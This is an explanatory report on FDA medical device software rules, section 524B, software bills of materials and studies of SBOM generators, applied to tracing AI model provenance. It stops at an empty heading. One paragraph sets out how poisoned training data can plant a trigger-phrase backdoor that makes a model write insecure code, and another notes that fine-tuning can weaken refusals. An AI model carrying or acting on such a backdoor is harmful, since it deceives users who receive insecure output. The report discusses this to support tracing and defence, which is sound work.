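# Lessons from medical device software regulation for documenting the provenance of AI models

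## Medical device software, AI models and the records kept on them

A medical device, in US law, is roughly any product that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the body by non-chemical means. Many devices now run on software, and some are only software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates them, and their makers must keep records of what the software contains, how it changed and what harm followed its sale. Developers of AI models have a similar record-keeping problem but fewer settled rules. They build on other people's models and datasets, alter them and pass on the results, often through a chain of several developers. Provenance means where a model or dataset came from, who made it and what they did to it. Device records may offer a pattern for documenting provenance, depending on what those records are for and how models are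 made.

### When software is a medical device

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a medical device, and FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* reproduces the definition. Whether a product meets it depends on intended use. FDA's *Step 1*, the opening page of an online questionnaire for developers, explains intended use as the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. The agency can infer this intent from what the firm writes, the product's design, or how the product reaches its buyers.

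Software can qualify as a medical device as part of hardware, like the code in a pacemaker, or on its own, running on an ordinary phone or server. FDA's examples include an app that estimates the risk of a skin lesion from an image, software that changes the settings of an infusion pump, and an algorithm that advises whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke centre. The agency separately assesses each function, meaning each distinct purpose of a product. In an example from FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, a product that stores, transfers and analyses data has three functions. If a function meets the definition of a medical device but poses little risk, the agency may choose not to enforce the rules.

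Congress took some software out of the definition in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions that software advising clinicians has to meet to escape:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic instrument or sensor system.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
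- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis of each recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

A program that matches a recorded diagnosis to treatment guidelines can meet all four conditions, but one that measures a suspected nodule on a CT scan fails the image condition, even if it comes with a clear explanation of how it reached its result.

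Medical device rules all depend on a product's purpose, so they fit AI awkwardly. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and its developer may make no medical claim for it. A hospital product built on that model can be a device, with all the duties that follow, while the model's developer may have no obligations to FDA.

### Checks before sale and duties afterwards

How closely the FDA reviews a device depends on its risk. Most low-risk devices (Class I) go on sale without review. Most moderate-risk devices (Class II) need clearance under the 510(k) route, in which the maker compares the new device with a predicate device, one already legally on the market. Most high-risk devices (Class III) need premarket approval. Novel devices of low to moderate risk can use a route called De Novo.

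FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) lists the documents the agency recommends, including a description of the software, a risk management file, requirements, an architecture diagram and test results. The agency asks for more detail where a flaw could create a probable risk of death or serious injury, before accounting for any safeguards. It therefore asks for more detail about a pacemaker than about a forehead thermometer.

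Two of the documents bear directly on tracing. The software version history is a dated table of the versions that the maker tested, with a short account of what changed in each. Its last entry is the release version, and it must state any difference between that version and the tested one and assess how the difference could affect safety. The list of unresolved anomalies covers known defects that the maker has decided to leave in, with the reason for each decision. FDA also uses the term "off-the-shelf software" for parts, such as operating systems, over which the device maker cannot claim full life-cycle control. A foundation model, which is a large general model that others build on, looks much like off-the-shelf software to a firm that downloads it.

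*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the system under which manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain adverse events after a device is sold. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. The system includes 30-day reports, and 5-day reports for events that call for urgent action to protect public health. It was developed around hardware such as stents and hip implants, and a model that slowly loses accuracy because its patients have changed does not fit easily under "malfunction".

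FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* explains that if the maker then repairs or withdraws the product to reduce a risk to health, it must tell the agency within 10 working days. FDA also grades recalls by hazard, with Class I the most serious, which is the reverse of the order used for device classes. Nearly all recalls are voluntary, and routine record-keeping makes them workable. FDA advises firms to code their products well enough to identify a bad lot, and to keep distribution records so that they can trace it.

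### Software bills of materials and vulnerability matching

Lot numbers identify whole products, but software also needs a record of its contents, because much of it consists of components that other people wrote. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of those components, and US law has required one for new internet-capable devices since 2023. The current baseline for its contents is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in the US and abroad. Under this baseline, an SBOM should give each component's name, version, producer, licence and identifier, the other components it depends on, and a hash (a short value computed from a file that changes if the file changes).

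Suppose a firm sells an infusion pump whose control program, PumpControl 2.1, uses three components. (The names are fictitious.)

| Component | Version | Producer | Needed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebPanel | 4.2 | Alder Software | PumpControl 2.1 |
| SealKit | 3.0 | Birch Security | PumpControl 2.1 |
| PackLib | 1.3 | a volunteer project | WebPanel 4.2 |

The pump maker chose WebPanel to draw the settings screen and SealKit to encrypt traffic. It may not know about PackLib, a compression library that came with WebPanel. A researcher then publishes an advisory warning that PackLib versions 1.0 to 1.3 let an attacker crash any program that uses them. A hospital that has its devices' SBOMs on file searches them for PackLib's identifier, finds the pump and sees that its version of PackLib, 1.3, is in the affected range. The last column shows that PackLib is part of WebPanel, which is part of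 PumpControl, so the hospital knows which supplier to call.

The pump may be safe despite the match. The maker may reply with a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, a notice of the product's status, such as affected, or unaffected because the pump never calls the faulty routine. When the maker ships PumpControl 2.2 with a repaired PackLib, it should also issue a new SBOM.

This works only if the advisory and the list name the component in the same terms, which is why CISA asks for at least one common identifier. A hospital that doesn't find PackLib on the list should also be able to conclude that the flaw does not affect it, but that conclusion is false if PackLib was left out by mistake. Authors should therefore mark missing information as unknown or withheld. The procedure also can't begin until somebody finds the flaw and publishes it.

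CISA counts AI systems among the components that an SBOM can list. But it lets an SBOM omit files that are not code, and it defines the hash field for executable files. Training datasets, and usually trained model files, are neither code nor executable. An SBOM could therefore name an AI system and meet the baseline without identifying the model file or the training data. CISA acknowledges that AI may need further fields, and the G7 countries have published separate guidance on them. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes such an SBOM as a map of the AI supply chain, with its components and their dependencies.

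### How developers make and alter a model

An AI model of the kind at issue is a fairly short program plus a very large set of numbers, its weights. The weights start out random. In pretraining, a training program runs the model over a huge body of text or images, measures the error L of its predictions, and moves every weight w a little in the direction that reduces the error:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

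Here η is a small step size. After enough repetitions, what the model has learned is spread across its weights, and no line in the file corresponds to a particular training document. PackLib sits in one place and an engineer can replace it, but removing one dataset's influence from a finished model may require training the model again.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. It uses the same procedure as the original training, but starts from finished weights and usually uses a much smaller dataset. Developers use it to teach a model a speciality, or to make it follow instructions and refuse dangerous ones. A later developer can weaken those refusals by fine-tuning the model again, sometimes unintentionally.

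Fine-tuning with an adapter takes less computing power than retraining the whole model, because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. In the common low-rank version, the model uses W + BA in place of a weight matrix W, where B and A are thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The developer can publish the adapter as a separate small file, which is useless without its base model, or add BA into W and publish a full set of new weights.

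Merging combines the weights of two or more models, normally of the same architecture. In the simplest case, each new weight is a weighted average of the corresponding weights in two models, αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂. This needs no training data. Because a merged model has more than one parent, the ancestry of models forms a network rather than a tree.

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can have a different size and architecture and share no weights with the teacher. Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. With four bits per weight, each weight takes one of 16 levels within its block. The quantised model usually behaves much like the original, but identical behaviour is not guaranteed.

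| Step | Resulting weights | Parent models | New training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | new, from a random start | none | yes |
| Fine-tuning | new | one | yes |
| Adapter | base unchanged, small extra set | one | yes |
| Merging | new | two or more | no |
| Distillation | new | the teacher, and any model the student started from | yes, the teacher's outputs |
| Quantisation | new, a rounded copy | one | none, or a small sample for calibration |

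A hash shows only whether two weight files are identical. The hash of a quantised copy is no more similar to the original's hash than to an unrelated model's.

A deployed AI service can also change while its weights stay the same. The operator may rewrite the instructions the model receives before each conversation, alter a safety filter, connect a new source of documents or update the software that runs the model. Users would notice these changes only through the service's answers.

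### Provenance, lineage and version history

Lineage is the part of provenance that covers which earlier models and datasets a model came from. Version history is the sequence of releases under one product name. People easily confuse the two because they mostly coincide in ordinary software, where version 2 is version 1 with edits. In AI, a new version can be built on a different model. Suppose version 1 of a clinic's note-summarising service is foundation model A, fine-tuned on the clinic's letters. For version 2, the supplier switches to foundation model B, fine-tunes it on the same letters and quantises the result. Version 2 follows version 1 in the version history, but its lineage runs back through the fine-tuned model to B and does not include A. The full provenance would also include who carried out each step, where the letters came from and how the supplier cleaned them.

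A model's lineage differs from its dependencies in the SBOM sense. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate. An adapter's base model fits this definition, but the parent of a fully fine-tuned model does not, because the fine-tuned model still runs if its parent is no longer available. The closest parallel in CISA's document is its advice on copied code, which an SBOM may list as a local copy of the original project so that flaws in the original remain traceable. A record of model lineage would have to extend this exception to every derived model, listing the parent even when the model can run without it.

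A model's descent matters because defects can pass from parent to descendant. Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Often the aim is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. An attacker might plant documents in which an odd phrase always precedes insecure code, and a model trained on them could behave normally until someone types the phrase. If the pretraining data of model B were poisoned, the clinic's supplier could document its own letters perfectly and still ship the backdoor. Tracing the problem would require a record of B's data as well as a record that B was the parent. Like an SBOM match without a VEX statement, these records would establish exposure to the bad data but not its effect.

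### Three tracing questions

A record is useful only if it helps someone investigating a suspect model or dataset answer three questions.

1. Which deployed models trained on a dataset that has turned out to be poisoned?
2. From which models does this one descend?
3. What changed before its behaviour became less safe?

Finding every model trained on a given dataset resembles a recall, which starts from a defect and traces every product that contains it. This requires records from many developers that can be searched together. Tracing a model's descent means working backwards from that model, and the search ends if a parent model is unrecorded. Tracking how a system has changed requires dated records of its prompts and filters as much as of its weights.

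No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Laws and guidance establish what a maker has to record, but only comparing inventories with the software they describe can show whether the inventories are accurate. Adverse event reports and recalls show whether harm in the field can be traced to a product and a cause. The early signs for AI are poor. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to AI-enabled devices, and none gave the location of the event. FDA's files on modified devices offer some evidence of descent because makers name a predicate in a 510(k) submission, though a predicate is a comparator and need not be an ancestor.

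On the AI side, surveys of public model repositories can measure how often developers name a parent model. Poisoning experiments have an advantage over field data because the researchers know exactly which examples they planted, so they can measure how well exposure predicts bad behaviour. Engineering prototypes can show that a signed, checkable record is feasible, but not that developers will keep one. Incidents in deployed AI services provide the most direct evidence on the question about change, but the company that had the incident usually wrote the account.

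## How software bills of materials became a requirement for medical devices

The SBOM requirement for medical devices began as a nonbinding recommendation from the Health Care Industry Cybersecurity Task Force, which worked under the US Cybersecurity Act of 2015. After consulting the industry for a year, the task force published a report in 2017 recommending that manufacturers create a "bill of materials" for each device, listing its equipment, software, open-source parts and materials, with any known risks of each. The task force reported that few manufacturers produced such lists, and that hospitals may keep a device for 10, 15 or 20 years, often long after support for its software has ended.

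FDA took up the idea in draft guidance in October 2018, proposing that makers submit a "cybersecurity bill of materials" listing hardware as well as software. A pilot already under way left out hardware because identifying hardware parts was a hard problem of its own, and FDA's current guidance asks only for a list of software.

### What the pilot tested

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, ran the wider project that included this pilot. In June 2018 it began bringing together companies from several industries to work out how software makers could disclose the components they use. Device makers and hospitals formed one of the working groups, and NTIA's *Software Component Transparency* (2019) describes their proof of concept. Staff from three manufacturers (Abbott, Philips and Siemens Healthineers) and four hospital groups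 (Cedars-Sinai, Christiana Care, Mayo Clinic and NewYork-Presbyterian) took part.

Each manufacturer received a list of its devices that the hospitals owned, picked one or two, and wrote SBOMs for them in one or both of two existing formats. The hospitals downloaded the files from a shared folder. They tried to load them into their existing tools, such as asset databases and security monitoring systems, and to match the components against the US National Vulnerability Database. The group deliberately kept vulnerability information out of the SBOMs because new flaws appear after a list is written, so hospitals would have to do the matching themselves in practice.

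Matching allowed all the hospitals to quickly identify components with known flaws, and they expected the extra step to delay purchasing only slightly. But the conditions were favourable because the manufacturers had volunteered, chosen the devices themselves and agreed on the layout of the files beforehand.

Even so, the group ran into several problems. No authoritative source existed for the names of components or suppliers, so two manufacturers could list the same component under different names. The hospitals had to match names by hand, with varying success. Manufacturers found dependency information hard to extract, and none supplied it. In the infusion pump example, a hospital might have seen PackLib on the list but not that it came with WebPanel. An SBOM could also list an operating system and its version without showing which patches the manufacturer had installed. The hospitals'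 asset databases could not import the files without modification.

Some of the difficulty came from how manufacturers kept their records. NTIA (2019) reported in a June briefing on the pilot that some had a central repository of components for all their products and others did not. Manufacturers produced the lists by hand or with partial automation. Lawyers were also an obstacle, and NTIA put legal requirements and non-disclosure near the start of its guide for hospitals that wanted to run a similar exercise.

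The pilot left two gaps that matter particularly for tracing. It did not test updates, so nobody had to manage successive versions of an SBOM or tell a hospital that a device's contents had changed. Nobody checked the lists against the devices either. The hospitals accepted the lists as supplied, and all of them noticed that they had no way to audit a list's accuracy or completeness.

A larger second phase involved seven manufacturers and eight health care providers. NTIA's *Healthcare SBOM Proof of Concept* (2021) reports progress on the naming problem, through shared conventions and two kinds of standard identifier, and early trials of VEX statements. Component hashes remained an "unrealized" goal, so participants could identify a component by name but had not shown that they could confirm the exact file. CISA's slides from February 2024, *Healthcare SBOM POC* (2024), still listed wider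 adoption and automatic sharing among the aims of the next phase. The pilot is good evidence that manufacturers can write these lists and hospitals can read them, but weak evidence about routine use.

### Federal purchasing and the 2021 minimum elements

The trade magazine 24x7 wrote that President Biden's Executive Order 14028 of May 2021 gave SBOMs "a major boost". The order used the government's purchasing power by calling for guidance under which federal suppliers would give buyers an SBOM. It also told the Commerce Department to define what an SBOM must contain. NTIA published the resulting minimum elements on 12 July 2021. They included seven data fields: the author of the SBOM, the time of writing and, for each component, its supplier, name, version, other identifiers and dependencies.

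In September 2022, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) followed with memorandum M-22-18, in which it told agencies to obtain an attestation from their software suppliers. An attestation is a signed statement that particular steps took place, in this case that the supplier had followed specified secure development practices. Agencies could also ask for an SBOM. CISA was still working under this memorandum when it published a draft revision of the minimum elements, *2025 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2025).

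In January 2026, OMB rescinded M-22-18 with memorandum M-26-05, which lets each agency decide what assurance it wants based on risk. Agencies can still require an attestation or an SBOM in their contracts, but the government-wide instruction to collect attestations is gone. The device requirement has lasted better because Congress put it into a statute, whereas a new memorandum can end a requirement that rests on purchasing policy.

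### Section 524B

In 2019 and 2020, researchers disclosed two sets of flaws, URGENT/11 and SweynTooth, in components used in many kinds of medical device. In March 2022, a member of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the *PATCH Act of 2022*, a bill on device cybersecurity. Congress passed a revised version that December as part of a large spending law. The revised version added section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*.

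The section applies to a "cyber device", which must meet all three parts of a definition:

- It includes software that the sponsor (the firm applying to sell it) has validated, installed or authorised.
- It has the ability to connect to the internet.
- It has technological characteristics, again validated, installed or authorised by the sponsor, that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats.

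FDA interprets "ability to connect" to cover any device that can reach the internet by any means, whether or not the maker intended it. Its examples include Bluetooth, USB and serial ports. An infusion pump that a technician services through a USB port once a year would meet this criterion.

The sponsor of a cyber device has four duties. It must give FDA a plan for finding and handling vulnerabilities after sale, including a procedure for disclosing them. It must maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security and make patches available, on a regular cycle for known unacceptable flaws and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks. It must provide an SBOM that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. It must also comply with any further requirements FDA sets by regulation. FDA may exempt types of device from these duties but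 must publish a list of those exemptions.

These duties apply to submissions made on or after 29 March 2023. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that section 524B covers a device authorised earlier only if its maker changes it in a way that requires a new submission. A pump that went on sale in 2015 and has had no such change therefore needs no SBOM under the section. If hospitals keep devices for as long as the task force reported, some connected devices could remain outside the law into the 2040s.

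### What happens when the SBOM is missing

Section 524B makes cybersecurity information a mandatory part of a device submission, and FDA can decline to accept a submission that is incomplete. The section has no separate clause on refusal, although *FDA finalizes advice on cybersecurity info to include in device submissions*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the law as empowering FDA to refuse submissions that lack the information. In a March 2023 notice, FDA (2023) said that until 1 October it would generally not refuse a submission solely for lacking this information, but would work with the sponsor to obtain it. That grace period has ended. FDA now checks 510(k) submissions partly through an electronic form, and puts the file on hold if the cybersecurity part lacks accurate answers or the relevant attachments.

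FDA can reject a complete submission if it doesn't show that the device is adequately secure. The agency gives the example of software for an alarm at a central nursing station that lacks the encryption needed to protect against a newly identified threat. If the maker can't supply adequate data, FDA would probably find the product not substantially equivalent to its predicate device, and the maker couldn't market it through the 510(k) route.

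FDA can insist on an SBOM mainly during its review before sale, because the enacted law gives it less power to enforce the duty after authorisation. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) states that breach of section 524B(b)(2), the duty to maintain secure processes and issue patches, is a prohibited act under the wider statute. The prohibited-act provision does not cover the SBOM duty, which is in (b)(3). The stricter PATCH Act bill would have made any breach of the section a prohibited act, and would have treated a device as misbranded if its maker failed to provide the SBOM.

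### Who receives the list

Section 524B requires the sponsor to provide the SBOM to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes FDA. The bill had described the components as ones "that will be provided to users", but the enacted text omits those words. The section doesn't require the maker to give the list to a hospital, and it doesn't require FDA to publish the lists it receives.

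This limits the duty's usefulness for tracing. A hospital can search for PackLib only in the SBOMs it holds, and it may never have seen the SBOM for a pump it uses, even if FDA has it on file. A collection of SBOMs at one agency could in principle help answer the recall-type question of which products contain a given component, but section 524B does not create a service for searching them.

FDA tries to close the gap through guidance on labelling, which in device law includes the documents that come with a product. The agency recommends that makers provide SBOM information to users "on a continuous basis", in a machine-readable format, and keep the links up to date if they use an online portal. It also warns that labelling with too little cybersecurity information may make a device misbranded. This warning gives the recommendation some weight, but it is much less direct than an instruction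 to deliver the SBOM.

### The guidance of February 2026

FDA's cybersecurity guidance for medical devices grew from nine pages in 2014 to 57 in September 2023, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. The 2023 version added details on what to put in a software bill of materials. FDA revised the guidance in June 2025 and again on 3 February 2026. The latest revision is mostly administrative. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance to align with quality management* (2026) notes that FDA issued it under a procedure for minor changes and clarifications. Al-Faruque's *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (2026) reports that the revision replaces references to the old quality system rules for device makers with references to the new ones.

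In FDA guidance, "should" means a recommendation, not a legal requirement, unless the guidance cites a specific statute or regulation. Because the guidance quotes section 524B at length, its recommendations are easy to confuse with the law, so the table separates the two.

| Subject | Section 524B requires | FDA's guidance recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | FDA | Users too |
| Components | Commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software | Also the maker's own components and the dependencies further up the chain |
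| Details of each component | None specified | NTIA's baseline fields, plus the level of support and its end date |
| Format | None specified | Machine-readable |
| Updating the list | No explicit rule | Regular updates to reflect changes in marketed devices |
| Known flaws | A plan to monitor and address them, and patches | Identification of each one, how the maker discovered it, and an assessment of its risk |

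Under the guidance, a maker that can't supply the SBOM information should provide a justification instead. Section 524B doesn't provide this option for cyber devices, although FDA may exempt whole types of device.

When a device modification requires a new submission and could affect cybersecurity, such as a new encryption method, FDA asks for full documentation. If the modification is unlikely to affect cybersecurity, the maker may submit less about its processes but must still provide an SBOM. FDA's examples of such modifications include an algorithm change that does not alter the architecture, software structure or connectivity. Retraining an AI model inside a device could fit that description. If so, the new SBOM might list exactly the same third-party components as the old one, even though the device makes different predictions. FDA has other rules for judging whether such a change is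 safe, but SBOMs were not designed to detect it.

### The minimum elements of July 2026

On 29 July 2026 CISA and 17 partner agencies replaced NTIA's minimum elements. They kept the seven original fields, changed some of their names and definitions, and added ten more fields.

| | In the 2021 version | Added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| About the SBOM | Author, timestamp | Author's signature, SBOM version, format name, format version, tool name, tool version, generation context |
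| About each component | Producer (formerly "supplier"), name, version, identifiers, dependency relationship | Hash value, hash algorithm, licence |

Several of the additions would have helped in the hospital pilot. A hash identifies an executable file even when two manufacturers call it by different names. The SBOM version shows that the author has issued a revised list. Generation context records whether a tool made the list before, during or after the build, the step that turns source code into a working program. Lists made at different stages can differ.

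The change in which dependencies must be listed may matter more than any new field. The 2021 version required only top-level dependencies, so a pump maker could have listed WebPanel, left out the PackLib inside it and still met the standard. The 2026 version calls for all components, including indirect dependencies. CISA justifies this by pointing to improvements in SBOM tools since 2021.

The signature gives assurance of who signed an SBOM and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are accurate or complete. If the pump maker's tool misses PackLib and the maker signs the result, the signature will verify and the hospital will still miss the flaw. CISA places the accuracy, coverage and completeness of the data outside the scope of its document. It suggests that recipients could use other sources, such as tools that analyse the finished program, to detect missing components.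 The hospitals in the first pilot had raised the same problem seven years earlier.

CISA is nevertheless more confident in the accuracy of SBOM data than NTIA was. NTIA had included an element asking recipients to tolerate mistakes because the practice was immature. CISA drops that element, stating in its change log that data quality has improved enough for recipients to expect accurate data, but it gives no measurement of the improvement.

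CISA's minimum elements do not bind device makers directly. CISA states that they create no new requirements, and FDA's guidance, which is five months older, still refers makers to an NTIA document from October 2021.

### The European contrast

The European Union requires SBOMs through a general product law, the Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847). The Act covers "products with digital elements", which include most connected hardware and software. Manufacturers must include an SBOM in the technical documentation, covering at least the top-level dependencies. Authorities can ask to see the SBOM, but manufacturers do not have to publish it. Most of the Act's duties apply from 11 December 2027.

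The Cyber Resilience Act excludes products that fall under the EU's 2017 regulations on medical devices and in vitro diagnostics. Those regulations require makers to take account of information security when they develop software, but they do not mention an SBOM. In the United States, section 524B expressly requires the maker of a connected infusion pump to provide an SBOM, while these EU laws do not. The Cyber Resilience Act will require an SBOM for an ordinary hospital network router, which section 524B does not cover.

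### Duties and use

Legal texts show who must provide an SBOM, but they are poor evidence of whether anyone reads it. Section 524B does not require anyone to count the SBOMs that FDA receives or the flaws they help find. SC Media reported, and a senior FDA policy adviser confirmed, that hospitals were adding SBOM requirements to their purchasing contracts, which suggests that buyers want them. Such a contract can entitle a hospital to a copy, which the statute does not, but it does not show that the hospital reads it.

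FDA recommends that makers track three figures that would show results: the percentage of identified vulnerabilities they have patched, the time from identifying a vulnerability to patching it, and, where known, the time from a patch's release to its installation in devices in the field. Makers would report these figures to the agency in submissions and in the annual reports on devices with premarket approval, but the guidance makes no provision for publishing them. Because the figures would measure the whole process of handling vulnerabilities, they would not show whether a maker that patched quickly had found the affected devices through its SBOMs or through its engineers' memory.

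## How well software bills of materials have worked

Section 524B requires makers of connected devices to give FDA an SBOM, but most of the evidence on whether SBOMs are accurate or useful comes from outside medicine. Researchers have run SBOM generators, which write the lists automatically, on thousands of public software projects, and have interviewed people at software companies. Independent checks of device SBOMs and studies of hospitals using them are hard to find, if any exist. The closest is the health care pilot, which its own participants ran and reported on.

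Security incidents are a separate kind of evidence, since they involve real devices but weren't designed as tests. They can show what a software bill of materials would have needed to contain, but not how much time it would have saved.

### Different tools, different lists

A generator usually reads files that developers keep for their package manager, the program that fetches components from public collections. A manifest lists the components the developer asked for, often with a range of acceptable versions. A lock file lists the exact version of everything the package manager installed, including components that other components require. In the infusion pump example, the manifest would list WebPanel, but only the lock file would list PackLib 1.3.

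Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six SBOM generators on 3,287 public repositories of C/C++, Java and Python code in October 2024 and again a year later with newer versions of the same tools, producing 55,444 SBOMs. Average agreement between tools on which packages a project contained was between 7.84% and 12.77%, depending on the language. The gaps persisted in the second round, and tools often disagreed with their own earlier versions. A hospital comparing last year's SBOM with this year's could therefore see changes caused by the tool rather than the device.

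Disagreement alone doesn't show which tool is right. Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, compared four generators on 10,000 repositories, then checked the generators' accuracy on 600 of those repositories. For each of the 600, they worked out the full set of components from the programming language's own tools or from lock files. The table gives the average share of those components that each generator found.

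| Generator | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 57.3% | 38.2% | 86.7% |
| Microsoft | 66.4% | 98.4% | 80.3% |
| Trivy | 32.3% | 54.9% | 26.5% |
| Syft | 34.1% | 36.9% | 40.0% |

Microsoft's tool found nearly every Java component but only two thirds of the Python ones. The lists also contained spurious entries. Even with the most precise tool, fewer than half the entries on a Python list, on average, matched a component in the reference set.

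Some of the low figures arise because generators deliberately leave out certain packages. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) tested three generators on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects, with a fresh lock file for each. On JavaScript, cdxgen covered 98.72% of the packages in the lock files, Syft 43.78% and Trivy 32.71%. Syft and Trivy scored lower mainly because they leave out many development dependencies, such as testing tools, which don't normally ship with the product. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 production components and none of the 4,930 development ones. It listed both kinds in projects that used a different package manager.

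A hospital has little use for a list of the pump maker's testing tools, so the 43.78% figure exaggerates the danger to the hospital. The inconsistency is harder to excuse, because a recipient who doesn't know which rule the tool applied can't tell whether the product lacks a component or the tool skipped it. Prado and colleagues argue that fixing individual tools won't solve this, because the standards describe how to record a component but not which components to list.

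### What a lock file can and can't fix

*A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) is more optimistic about generators. Given lock files from Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP projects, Syft and Trivy produced identical lists that matched the lock files completely. The paper concludes that much of the earlier disagreement came from giving the tools manifests instead of lock files.

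That advice is useful, but the test was easy because the lock file was both the tools' input and the standard for judging their output. It shows that the tools can copy a lock file correctly, but it didn't check whether the lock file describes the finished product. The result also may not hold everywhere. Prado and colleagues found that a later version of Trivy, run on different projects, covered only 83.85% of Rust packages from lock files.

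Many projects also have no lock file. Of the 2,414 repositories that Zhou and colleagues collected, 741 kept one in the main folder. They give the example of gym, a widely used OpenAI library for training AI systems by trial and error. Its manifest listed 15 dependencies, and both tools found five of them. After the researchers converted the manifest and generated a lock file, both found 32. In tests by Prado and colleagues, Syft and Trivy produced an empty SBOM when there was no lock file. A careless recipient could take that to mean the product had no outside components.

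Some components never appear in a lock file. *Poking Around in the Dark* (Reichmann, Krane and colleagues, 2026) tested five generators on small programs in six languages, each of which included a known component in a particular way, for 225 tests in total. Most tools handled components from a package manager well. None detected a source file that a developer had copied into the program. When the build process linked a component into the finished program, two tools found it in Java and none found it in Rust or C. Much device firmware is written in C, so this gap may matter more for medical devices than for web applications.

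Reichmann and colleagues conclude that none of the five tools can produce an SBOM good enough for security work. They tested the tools on artificial programs, so the results show what the tools miss but not how often it occurs in real products. They also trace part of the problem to conflicting definitions. By their reading, a system library counts as a component under the US executive order of 2021 but not under NTIA's definition, so two careful manufacturers could list different components for the same pump.

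SBOM entries often lack required details even when they identify the component correctly. None of the three generators that Prado and colleagues tested ever filled in the supplier's name, one of NTIA's seven original fields, and only cdxgen supplied hashes. Bhuiyan and colleagues found that no SBOM from GitHub met NTIA's baseline, again because the supplier was missing. These 2026 results fit poorly with CISA's July statement that recipients can now expect accurate data. A device maker can correct a generated list by hand, but these studies did not measure how often makers do so.

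### From a list to a vulnerability

Errors in the list carry over into the search for vulnerabilities. When Bhuiyan and colleagues searched OSV, a public vulnerability database, for the components that each of the four generators listed, the number of vulnerabilities differed significantly between generators in each of the ten languages. A higher number isn't necessarily better, because if an entry has no exact version, OSV returns every vulnerability ever recorded for that component. A search for version 77.0.3 of setuptools, a Python packaging library, returned two vulnerabilities, while a search without the version returned six.

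*The Impact of SBOM Generators on Vulnerability Assessment in Python* (2024) points out that users of GitHub's generator also can't request an SBOM for a particular past release, so a scanner may check a list that doesn't match the code in use. For a hospital running PumpControl 2.1, a perfect SBOM for 2.2 could be worse than none, since it would show the repaired PackLib rather than the unrepaired one the hospital is running.

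Scanners also raise false alarms when SBOMs are accurate. Zhou and colleagues took 16 repositories whose SBOMs matched their lock files, ran two vulnerability scanners and checked each alert against the source code. They confirmed only nine of the 113 alerts, a false alarm rate of 92.0%. The flagged components were present, but usually the program never used the faulty part. One project set off ten alerts through activesupport, a large Ruby library, although it used only a small part of the library and never loaded the vulnerable modules.

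Checking whether each program ever called the faulty function cut the alerts from 113 to 42 and kept all nine confirmed ones. A similar automated check on 12 projects in the Go language cut 121 alerts to 31. It worked because Go's vulnerability database lists the affected functions in machine-readable form, which most advisories for other languages don't do. Sixteen repositories is a small sample, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed unusual ways to attack. The rate of false alarms could be quite different for a device, but their cause would apply to any search by component name and version.

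### VEX statements

VEX statements are meant to deal with this problem. A maker can report that a product is affected, not affected, fixed or still under investigation. For "not affected", it can choose from five standard reasons. For a flaw in PackLib's routine for unpacking files, these reasons might apply to the infusion pump as follows.

| Reason the product is not affected | What it could mean for the pump |
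|---|---|
| The component is absent | The SBOM listed PackLib by mistake |
| The vulnerable code is absent | The maker built PackLib without the unpacking routine |
| The product never runs the vulnerable code | WebPanel packs files but never unpacks them |
| An attacker can't control the vulnerable code | The pump unpacks only files that it wrote itself |
| Another protection already blocks the attack | The pump rejects malformed files before PackLib opens them |

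Participants in the health care pilot were still working on "not affected" statements in VEX format in February 2024, according to slides from CISA. Zhou and colleagues point out that VEX is only a format for communicating a finding, so somebody still has to do the analysis. Using VEX moves that work from the hospital to the device maker, which knows the code and has to do the analysis only once.

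The hospital then has to trust the maker, which has an interest in finding that its product is not affected. A statement can also go out of date. If PumpControl 2.3 starts to unpack files from a USB stick, a "not affected" finding for version 2.2 no longer applies, even though the list of components hasn't changed.

### Whether recipients use the lists

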